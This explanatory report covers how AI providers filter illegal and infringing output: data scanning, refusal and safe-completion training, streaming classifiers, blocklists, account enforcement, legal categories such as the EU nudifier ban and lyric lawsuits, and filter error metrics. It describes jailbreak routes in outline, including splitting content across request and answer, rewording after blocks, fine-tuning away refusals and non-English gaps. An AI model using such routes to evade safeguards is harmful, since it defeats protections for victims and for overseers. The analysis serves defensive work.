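A scan can produce results like this even if it is rarely wrong. Suppose a company scans a billion pictures, 1,000 of which are illegal, and wrongly matches one innocent picture in 10,000. It will get about 100,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct matches. Amazon had also deliberately set a loose threshold, which was sensible for filtering training data, since a developer with billions of pictures can easily do without a million of them, but poor for deciding what to report to a child-protection hotline. Amazon says it has since added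 more filtering that greatly reduces false alarms. It did not say how many illegal files the scan missed.

Removing abuse images from the training data does not by itself prevent a model from producing such images. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may still produce illegal material. This is a good reason to remove lawful pornography too. OpenAI said in a letter to a senator that it filtered sexually explicit material during training. Such filtering would also make the beach request harder to fulfil, because a model that has learned little about naked bodies draws them badly.

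### Training the model to refuse

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers give the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. The model can then refuse the beach request without a separate filter.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness of this method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem but refused the one worded a little more suspiciously. The training had taught the model to react more to the apparent intent of a request than to the danger of the answer.

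OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with a different method, which it calls safe-completion. In the first stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. In the second stage, one scoring model rates each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the two scores multiplied together:

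reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. Complete instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows. A refusal can also earn a good reward if it gives a reason and offers something useful.

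Yuan and colleagues compared two models whose training differed only in this respect. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the other model's. The difference in helpfulness was much larger, with reviewers finding the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. In automated grading, GPT-5's share of safe answers to openly malicious requests was about 10 percentage points higher than o3's, but those two models also differed in many other ways.

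The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A safeguard's failure rate does not measure how harmful the failures are.

Similar work includes *ALTSTEER* (2026), which aims to keep the model's refusals while adding explanations and constructive alternatives. Such methods suit questions that have a safe general answer, as many questions about chemistry or computer security do. With the beach photograph, the model could offer to change the background instead. These methods are less useful for child sexual abuse material, where the only acceptable response is to refuse.

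### Checking the request

The system can check an upload before the model starts work. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company compares uploaded pictures with hashes of known abuse material and runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find abuse material that is not yet known. The beach photograph would pass both checks because it is an ordinary picture of an adult and only the instruction is a problem.

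The simplest check on the instruction is a blocklist of words, phrases or web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse material. A blocklist is fast and cheap, and anyone reviewing a decision can see which entry caused it. But it catches only what is on it, so Larkspur's English list missed requests in Polish. It can also block harmless requests, such as questions about naked mole rats if the list contains "naked".

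A classifier can generalise beyond particular words. To build one, developers usually collect thousands of examples, label each as allowed or prohibited, and train a model to predict the label. The classifier has to infer the rule from these examples because it isn't given the policy itself, so if the policy changes, developers must label new examples and retrain it.

The inputs a classifier accepts matter as much as its accuracy. OpenAI's moderation service, which other companies can build into their products, accepts both text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI discloses this limit in its guidance and tells developers that the service does not replace dedicated tools for detecting abuse material. A company that overlooked this could send every image through the service without checking any of them for sexual content involving minors.

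OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a third kind of check, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The developer supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. Larkspur's policy might forbid removing clothes from a picture of a real person unless the site has a record of that person's consent. If the law changed, Larkspur could rewrite that rule without retraining the model.

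The models process only text, so they could check Larkspur's instructions but not its pictures. They are also slower and more expensive than small classifiers, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including claims that do not reflect the developer's policy.

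In the same report, the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, and a reasoning model that OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2%. These scores understate how often the models applied a single policy correctly, because the testers gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every one right. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47% if its mistakes were independent (0.86⁵). OpenAI did not say how many policies it used, so readers cannot convert the scores into an error rate for a single policy.

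To limit computing use, OpenAI runs its internal reasoning model selectively. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out anything that might be relevant, and the reasoning model examines only that. In some recent launches, the company still used as much as 16% of its total computing for this kind of checking.

### Checking the answer as it appears

A text model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most chatbots show each token to the user as the model produces it, so a filter that waited for the whole answer would act after the user had seen the text.

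*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a model's answer while the model is still writing it. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built it to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content written in ordinary language. For example, it permitted explaining high-school chemistry but prohibited acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote large numbers of example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and rephrased these for variety, and trained two classifiers on the results.

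One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user keeps the text that has already appeared, so the system has to stop the answer before it reaches details that would help someone cause harm.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards for nearly all prohibited questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody submitted a method that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. One report seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered, an error that testing the classifier alone would have missed.

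The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of them, while the same model with only its safety training blocked 14%. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The paper's summary is easy to misread as describing one system, but the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype and the low overhead was measured on the later version.

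Later testing showed that people could get past the classifiers by splitting harmful content between the request and the answer so that neither looked harmful alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the two together. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often, but it needed 50% more computing power than the earlier pair.

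The researchers reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a small formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while writing. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not set it off. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those, the system combines both scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Developers can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users, because a first-stage alarm leads to another check rather than a refusal.

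| | Prototype (2025) | Practical version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Over 3,000 hours by people | Automated attacks | About 1,700 hours by people |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Over 95% of attacks blocked | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% |
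| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% | About 1% |

The figure of about 1% comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Part of that drop did not come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new system refused about a third less than that version.

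The evidence on robustness is strong but has limits. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak in the bounty programme for the first system, but Anthropic later said that someone had found one. Experts also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the second system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. All of these tests concerned written information about weapons. They show that a company can check every answer cheaply, but not how well a similar system would recognise an illegal picture.

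For pictures, the usual method is to run a classifier on the finished image, as Stable Diffusion did in 2022. If Larkspur's model produced a nude version of the beach photograph, the classifier should block it, whatever wording got the request through. A provider can also check before the output is finished. OpenAI says its internal reasoning model evaluates outputs step by step for image generation and for Sora 2, its video generator, and blocks unsafe ones in real time. Hash matching adds little at this stage, because the pictures are new.

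### Acting on the account

Someone whose request fails can change a few words and try again. A filter that checks each request separately misses this pattern, which reveals far more than any single attempt. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that providers look for repeated probing and gradual rewording. They can then slow the account down or pass the case to a human reviewer.

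At Larkspur's English failure rate of 0.4% per attempt, suspending an account after five blocked requests would cut a very persistent user's chance of success from 55% to about 2%. If the same person opens five accounts, the chance rises to nearly 10%. Account limits therefore work only if the provider can recognise people who return. OpenAI says that some banned users open new accounts and that its investigators look for them.

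Users who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify. OpenAI asks these companies to send a stable code for the user with every request, such as a hash of the user's email address. OpenAI can then connect repeated attempts without knowing the person's name, and the app's developer can ban that user instead of losing access for everybody. OpenAI tells developers when their users try to generate or upload abuse material, and it bans developers who fail to stop a persistent pattern.

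Providers can also choose milder measures. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings and limits on sharing as well as account closures. Users can appeal, which matters because a classifier's mistake can now restrict someone's account as well as block a picture. The user who asked to undress a colleague might get a warning or a suspension. OpenAI says it immediately bans users whose requests or uploads involve child sexual abuse material and reports the cases to NCMEC.

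A useful report gives investigators the account details, the file and the prompt, the time and likely location, and whether the material appears to be AI-generated. OpenAI also recommends that a person review automated alarms before the company reports them, and that companies combine reports about the same user. Amazon did neither well when it scanned its training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says that Amazon's reports did not include the files or their hashes.

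NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, points out that about 380,000 of them came from Amazon's scan and that none of those concerned AI-generated material. News coverage nevertheless treated the total as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. The form had a single box for anything related to generative AI, including old photographs found in training data and blocked written requests.

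OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. This could reflect more users, new features, better detection or more abuse. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or one piece of content. It reports attempts it blocked as well as illegal files people uploaded, so the increase does not show that its filters failed more often.

### What two layers miss together

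Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers gives their combined failure rate only if their errors are independent, meaning that a prohibited case that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. For example, if a request filter and an output filter each miss 10% of prohibited cases and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%.

If two filters each miss 10% of prohibited requests, the first will miss 100 out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, the second filter catches 90 of those and 10 get through, a combined miss rate of 1%. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, the second catches none of the 100, and the combined miss rate is still 10%.

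Most real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose 900 of the requests are in English and 100 are in Polish, and each filter misses 2% of the English requests (18) and 82% of the Polish ones (82), so each still misses 100 in total. If the filters' errors are independent within each language, about 67 of the Polish requests (100 × 0.82 × 0.82) and fewer than one of the English ones get past both filters. That is almost 7% of all the requests, roughly seven times the figure we get by multiplying the filters' overall miss rates, and nearly all of the failures are in Polish.

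The combined miss rate of two filters is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second filter also misses. A provider can learn that share only by testing the filters together. Sharma and colleagues ran such a test on a sample of prompts from their human testers. With the model's safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the earlier layers.

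Layers are more likely to fail on different cases if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier were less closely related than the scores of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A company that buys two filters trained on similar examples may get much less extra protection from the second than it expects. People trying to get around a system reduce its protection further by looking for requests that every layer misses.

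### When anyone can download the model

Most of these layers run on the provider's computers, so Juniper, the imaginary research group with the open-weight image generator, cannot rely on them. Even a probe like the one in Anthropic's system would be easy to remove from a downloaded copy, because it is a separate calculation and the model works without it.

Refusal training and data cleaning both carry over to downloaded copies of a model, but refusal training is fairly easy to undo. A model trained to refuse can still produce the material, and further training on a modest number of examples can reverse the refusals. If developers remove the material before training, the model never learns it, and anyone who wants to add the ability has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

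The clearest recent evidence for this comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards only after the main training, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. But they could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

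This result may not fully apply to pictures. A developer can remove pornography from the training data, but somebody else can train the published model on new pornography and share the retrained version. Knowledge about biological weapons is also scarcer and more technical than knowledge of what a naked body looks like. In a photo editor, the user supplies the victim's picture with the request, so removing that person from the training data would make little difference.

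Websites that distribute models can exercise some of the control that the developer has given up. After the LAION-5B findings, Thiel called for platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, Fortune reported. Removing it would make the model harder for new users to find but would not affect existing copies.

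## Turning legal categories into rules a filter can apply

A filter in any of these layers needs a rule for what to block, and statutes do not supply one that software can apply directly. Software can measure how much bare skin a picture shows or detect a slur in a sentence, but it cannot detect illegality itself, because that often depends on facts outside the file, such as whether the person in the picture consented to it.

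To apply the law through a filter, the provider's staff must divide an offence into categories a reviewer could recognise, collect examples that fall inside and outside each category, and choose the classifier score at which the filter acts. Even a classifier that learns those examples perfectly will be wrong wherever the examples don't match the law.

### How much context each offence needs

A filter needs the least context for child sexual abuse material, because almost nothing about the user or their reasons makes it lawful. The EU directive behind the ban also covers people who only appear to be children, and a classifier can estimate apparent age. Context still matters in some cases. For example, one part of the definition covers depictions of a child's sexual organs only if they serve primarily sexual purposes, which excludes an illustration in a paediatrics textbook. Recital 13 of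 the 2026 regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, also allows for police work and compliance testing where national law permits them. A public product can block these uses, since police officers and testers can use other systems.

For intimate material showing adults, the deciding fact is consent. But Rigotti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overlapping offences divergent logics* that the EU's directive on violence against women extends to girls, so its offence of sharing intimate material without consent may cover the same pictures as the rules on child abuse. A filter that accepts proof of consent should therefore ignore that proof whenever the person might be under 18.

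Laws on incitement and hate speech differ from country to country. An EU decision of 2008 requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. German law also punishes some public denial of the Holocaust. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most such speech unless the speaker means to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Even within one country, a hateful leaflet written by a chatbot may become criminal only when the user hands it out, because a chatbot's answer to one person is not yet public. A history teacher might want the same leaflet for a lesson on propaganda.

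Whether a statement is defamatory usually depends on whether it is true, and a filter can't tell from the wording alone whether "The mayor took a bribe" is true. In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng discusses a case from Kiel, Germany, where an automated portal published false statements about a company. The court held the operator directly liable whether or not it knew of the error. Feng considers this too strict, because the operator would have to check every output. The burden of proof also varies by country. In England the publisher generally has to prove that a statement is true, while in the United States a public figure who sues has to prove that it is false and that the publisher knew this or was reckless about whether it was true. A company can avoid the question by blocking a person's name, as OpenAI once did for a few names in ChatGPT, but this also blocks true statements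 about that person.

Copyright needs the most context, although copying itself is fairly easy to detect. A filter cannot determine from a song's lyrics alone whether reproducing them is lawful, as it may be if the user has a licence, the copyright has expired, or the result is a quotation in a review or a parody.

### Writing a rule for intimate images

The definition in Article 5(1)(ba) of the amended AI Act has four main elements: the material is realistic, the person is identifiable, it shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the person has not consented. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary photo-editing website, turns them into this rule. Block a finished picture if:

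- a classifier scores it above 0.8 for exposed intimate parts or sexual activity
- a second classifier scores it above 0.7 for looking like a photograph
- the user uploaded a photograph containing a face, or named a real person
- Larkspur has no record of that person's consent.

Each line replaces a legal element with something Larkspur can measure. The third is the roughest substitute. Larkspur looks at what the user supplied, because to find out whether a face belongs to a real person it would need to compare the face with pictures of everybody, which would seriously invade privacy.

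A surgeon uploads a patient's photograph to show her how she might look after breast reconstruction. The patient has signed a consent form at the clinic, but Larkspur has no copy, so the rule blocks the picture. Recital 12, however, expressly excludes medical simulations from the ban if the patient has consented. The rule would also block a painter who uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a lifelike nude study. She has consented by making the request, but Larkspur cannot tell that the face is hers.

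Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his former partner, taken from behind, and asks for a version without clothes. The rule allows the result because the picture shows no face and he does not name her, but her friends could still recognise her by a tattoo. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, the person must be identifiable under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which includes people whom others can identify indirectly. The picture would therefore probably be unlawful. The definition also covers realistic audio, which a rule for pictures misses.

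Larkspur could improve the consent record. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argued during the negotiations that the law needed a precise definition of consent. The final text, published on EUR-Lex, requires consent "for that generation or manipulation". A person who agreed to a holiday photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it, and a box ticked by the user does not show that the person depicted agreed to anything. Larkspur would have to contact that person and record which alteration they accepted.

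Each added condition also gives the rule another way to fail. If the first three tests each recognise 95% of the pictures that meet their legal element, and their errors are independent, the rule catches only 86% of unlawful pictures (0.95³), even with perfect consent records. If Larkspur dropped the tests for realism and for a real person, the rule would catch 95%, but it would also block drawings and nudes of invented people, who cannot supply a consent record. AlgorithmWatch had asked lawmakers to clarify that the ban should generally not cover depictions of people who do not exist, and the final text requires an identifiable person. A company may still prefer the broader rule because the AI Act sets no penalty for blocking a lawful nude.

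### Standard lists of hazards

Companies can start from a published list of categories, usually called a hazard taxonomy. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses 12 categories in AILuminate, a safety test it released in December 2024. Llama Guard 4, an open-weight classifier for text and images that Meta released in April 2025, has 14. Twelve correspond to the MLCommons categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content. The two categories Meta added are false information about elections and the abuse of tools that run code.

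Shared categories let a company compare two classifiers or change supplier without rewriting its whole policy. But the categories describe harm in general terms, for use in many countries, and several differ from the legal categories they resemble.

| Llama Guard 4 category | Nearest legal category | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | Child sexual abuse material | Includes written material, which the EU ban leaves out |
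| Sexual content | Non-consensual intimate material | Covers erotica in general, whether or not anyone consented |
| Hate | Incitement to hatred | Includes demeaning remarks that are often lawful, and traits such as age and serious disease that the EU's 2008 decision does not list |
| Defamation | Defamation | Protects living people only, though companies can also sue in many countries |
| Intellectual property | Copyright and related rights | Covers anything that "may violate" somebody's rights, with no test for a licence or parody |
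| Specialised advice | Usually none | Most medical, legal and financial information is lawful |

Llama Guard has no separate category for intimate pictures made without consent, which are one of the two kinds of material in the EU ban. A provider could truthfully say that its filter covers all 14 categories and still have no rule designed for these pictures. If it switched off the sexual content category to allow lawful erotica, it might lose most of its protection against them.

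Meta warns in its documentation for the Llama Guard models that the defamation, intellectual property and elections categories may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems for products where these categories matter a great deal. A small classifier that is given only a conversation cannot look up a court record or a licence.

### How GitHub Copilot checks for copied code

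GitHub Copilot suggests code as programmers type. In June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters (roughly three or four lines) that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Few companies publish such an exact threshold for a copyright filter.

The system compares a suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. According to its documentation, GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so recent code may be missing, and the index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions produce a match. A customer's administrators choose whether to turn on the blocking filter.

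The rule tests the length of a match, which is only loosely related to infringement. Many authors of public code let anyone reuse it with credit, but the filter blocks their code along with code that nobody may copy. It also blocks routine passages that are not original enough for copyright. But a copy of an original 120-character function is too short to trigger it. A longer copy could also get through if the model renamed the variables, assuming the comparison ignores only spacing.

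GitHub also lets customers allow matches and receive links to the files that contain the same code, with the name of the licence if the system finds one. The programmer can then add a credit, choose other code or ask a lawyer. This involves a person who knows what the code is for, but only after the system has let the copy through. The check is also incomplete. It covers suggestions that appear while the programmer is typing only if the programmer accepts them, and it does not cover suggestions the programmer has altered.

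### Song lyrics and the Anthropic case

In October 2023, several music publishers sued Anthropic in the United States, alleging among other things that its Claude models reproduced song lyrics. They listed 500 songs. The two sides settled part of the dispute in the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), an agreement that the court filed on 2 January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them consistently to new models and products. It may change them as long as it does not "materially diminish" how well they work.

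The publishers can notify Anthropic in writing if the guardrails fail to block lyrics or works derived from them. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain when and how it will fix the problem or say that it will not. The publishers can also go back to the judge.

The agreement does not describe the guardrails or give a detection rate, so nobody outside the case can tell how many matching words trigger them, how they treat a parody, or what baseline the parties would use to judge whether the guardrails had become less effective. The notice procedure partly makes up for this, because the publishers can report particular failures without knowing how the guardrails work.

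The two sides also disagree about when Anthropic began using copyright guardrails. In their March 2026 request for judgment, the publishers said that Anthropic had added them only after being sued (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in April that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Dated public descriptions of the filters would have made this disagreement easier to settle.

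Anthropic also argued that the person who enters a prompt is the one who infringes copyright, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the disputed outputs. In March 2025, the court had dismissed claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement, but allowed the publishers to amend them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the court found the publishers had not shown that other users infringed or that Anthropic knew of any such infringement. Anthropic says the publishers later dropped two of these claims but kept the claim that Anthropic itself infringes.

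At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Designers of a lyrics filter need the same categories. They could block exact lyrics by matching text, but catching distorted versions requires a looser comparison, which would also block some new songs that resemble old ones. As of 24 October, the judge had not ruled on the requests for judgment. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims but let them try again.

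### Memorised songs in the Munich court

A Munich court gave a much firmer answer in November 2025, when it held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. The court also held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself unauthorised copying. The case was still under appeal in July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

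If the ruling stands, even a perfect output filter would solve only half of the problem, because it would stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics but leave the copy inside the model. In the American case, the publishers argue that two earlier fair-use rulings differ from theirs because the authors in those cases had shown no infringing output. A reliable filter may therefore help a company defend its training in California but not in Munich.

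In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. The court barred Suno from copying certain protected works or training on them without permission. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages, but according to laut.de, the court has not made a final decision on payments. This judgment is not final either.

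### The EU's copyright measure

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.4 of its copyright chapter (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms. Developers of open-source models must instead warn users in the documentation, a duty that the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes was missing from the third draft.

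That draft had called for reasonable efforts to keep models from memorising protected content to the extent that they repeatedly produced infringing copies (Slaughter and May, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*). According to Communia (2025), an association that defends the public domain, the final version has no such measure at the level of the model and relies on safeguards against infringing output. Four months later, the Munich court treated the memorised copy as an infringement in its own right. A signatory could therefore comply fully with Measure 1.4 and still lose a case like GEMA's. The Code states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

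Measure 1.4 sets no matching length or failure rate. The words "in an infringing manner" leave room for lawful quotation and parody, but providers must work out how to recognise them. Quintais (2023), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, foresaw this problem when Parliament was debating a broader duty to prevent illegal output. He recommended that the law explicitly tell companies to protect quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, because the existing copyright exceptions for online platforms probably did not apply directly to generative models. Measure 1.4 names none of these uses. Blocking every 15-word match, for example, would satisfy most music publishers but also stop a critic from quoting two lines of a song.

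Measure 1.5 is a partial remedy because signatories must accept complaints from rightsholders and deal with them diligently. It offers nothing similar to users whose lawful parodies a filter has blocked. The signatories have since compared their methods at a meeting convened by the Commission. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*, they discussed measures during data selection, training and deployment.

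### Whether the model's developer should have to filter

Feng argues that companies should not have to filter outputs when they only supply a model to other businesses or release it as open source. Feng reasons that a general-purpose model has countless possible uses, while the company that builds an app on it decides what the app is for, sees how people use it and can foresee typical infringements. Suppliers can also deal with the risk by contract. Microsoft and Google, for example, promise to cover certain claims against their business customers, on conditions that include using technical filters. A developer that releases a model as open source no longer controls how it is used.

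Under Feng's proposal, a developer that offers its own public chatbot would still need to filter the chatbot's output. The duty would normally begin once the company learned of a specific infringement, usually from the rightsholder, and the filter should block only obvious infringements. Some services would have to look for problems without waiting for a notice. Feng's example is a case from Hangzhou, China, where a platform let users train and share small add-on files for an image generator. One file made the generator consistently produce Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, so the platform could foresee the result far more easily than with a general prompt.

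The Code takes the opposite approach to safeguards. Measure 1.4 applies whether a signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company under contract. This makes good practical sense because checking whether an output copies the training data requires that data or an index of it, and usually only the developer has either. A small company building a songwriting app on a purchased model would have nothing to search. If a thousand such companies each had to build a filter, they would also repeat the same expensive work. The draft law that Quintais discussed would have required model providers to help these companies add safeguards.

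The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Feng is writing about who should be liable under German law when an output harms somebody, and a company can owe a regulatory duty without being liable for every failure. Measure 1.4 requires "technical safeguards", but not necessarily an output filter. A developer could remove repeated copies of songs from the training data, which makes memorisation less likely and would still protect people who download an open model.

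Feng's case for an exemption is strongest for defamation, because the developer can't check the truth any better than the company running the app can, and for open-source models, because users can remove any separate filter. It is weakest for copied training data, because the developer could supply a matching tool much like GitHub's, and the songwriting company could switch it on, handle complaints and decide what to do about parodies and licensed songs.

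## Measuring what a filter catches and what it misses

Once a company has written its rules and chosen its thresholds, it can measure how often the filter makes mistakes. The usual method is to run the filter on examples that people have labelled as prohibited or permitted, then compare its decisions with the labels.

### Three rates

Counting a filter's correct decisions and its two kinds of error gives three rates:

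detection rate = prohibited items caught ÷ all prohibited items

false positive rate = permitted items blocked ÷ all permitted items

precision = prohibited items caught ÷ all items blocked

Researchers often call the detection rate "recall". The miss rate is the remainder, so a filter that detects 95% of prohibited items misses 5%. Precision is the chance that a block was correct, so it matters most to people who review blocked requests.

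A filter's detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a filter that blocks every request has a perfect detection rate. Suppose the nudity classifier at Larkspur, an imaginary photo-editing website, catches 99% of prohibited pictures and wrongly blocks 4% of permitted ones when the threshold is 0.5. At 0.8, it catches 93% and wrongly blocks 0.2%. If Larkspur advertised "99% detection and 0.2% false positives", it would be combining real results from two different thresholds, and no single setting would give a customer both.

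### One filter and 10 million requests

Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is for something illegal. Its filter flags 95% of the illegal requests (the detection rate) and 0.1% of the legal ones (the false positive rate).

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful requests | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

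The precision is 95 ÷ 10,095, or 0.94%. More than 99 of every 100 blocks are mistakes, although the filter lets through 99.9% of lawful requests.

If the filter caught all 100 illegal requests, its precision would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 8.7%. Precision also depends on how rare illegal requests are, which the filter's developers don't control. On a test set in which half the items are illegal, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9%. A company that quotes precision therefore needs to say what share of the test items were illegal.

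Whether a precision of 0.94% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. A user whose harmless request is refused can rephrase it, so 10,000 mistaken blocks in 10 million requests may be tolerable. If the service closed an account or sent a police report after every block, it would wrongly accuse about 10,000 people to find 95 requests for illegal output. Amazon's scan of its training data produced mostly false alarms for the same reason.

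Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative. The filter in the table is right 99.9% of the time, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.999% of the time, because only 100 of the 10 million requests are illegal. Some companies publish error rates under EU law, and readers need to know which rate each figure represents to interpret it.

The service can find its false alarms by reviewing blocked requests, but its misses are much harder to find. If its staff read 10,000 randomly chosen requests that the filter let through, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the five illegal ones. Developers therefore estimate the detection rate from test sets of prohibited requests, and the estimate becomes less reliable the less those requests resemble what people really type.

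Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns that a higher number of harmful outputs may reflect wider testing or better detection rather than a more dangerous system. A company that reports 3 failures could therefore have a worse filter than one that reports 300. A count is somewhat more useful when the company also gives the number of attempts and explains how testers chose them.

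### Coverage as a table of rates

A full account of a filter's coverage is a table with a separate rate for each combination of content, language and medium. Part of Larkspur's table might look like this:

| Content in edited photographs | English requests | Polish requests |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate pictures of adults | 99.6% stopped (500 tests) | 88% stopped (500 tests) |
| Hateful slogans | 90% stopped (200 tests) | Not tested |
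| Child sexual abuse material | Not tested | Not tested |

"Not tested" is different from zero. The filter may work quite well on Polish slogans, but Larkspur has no evidence that it does.

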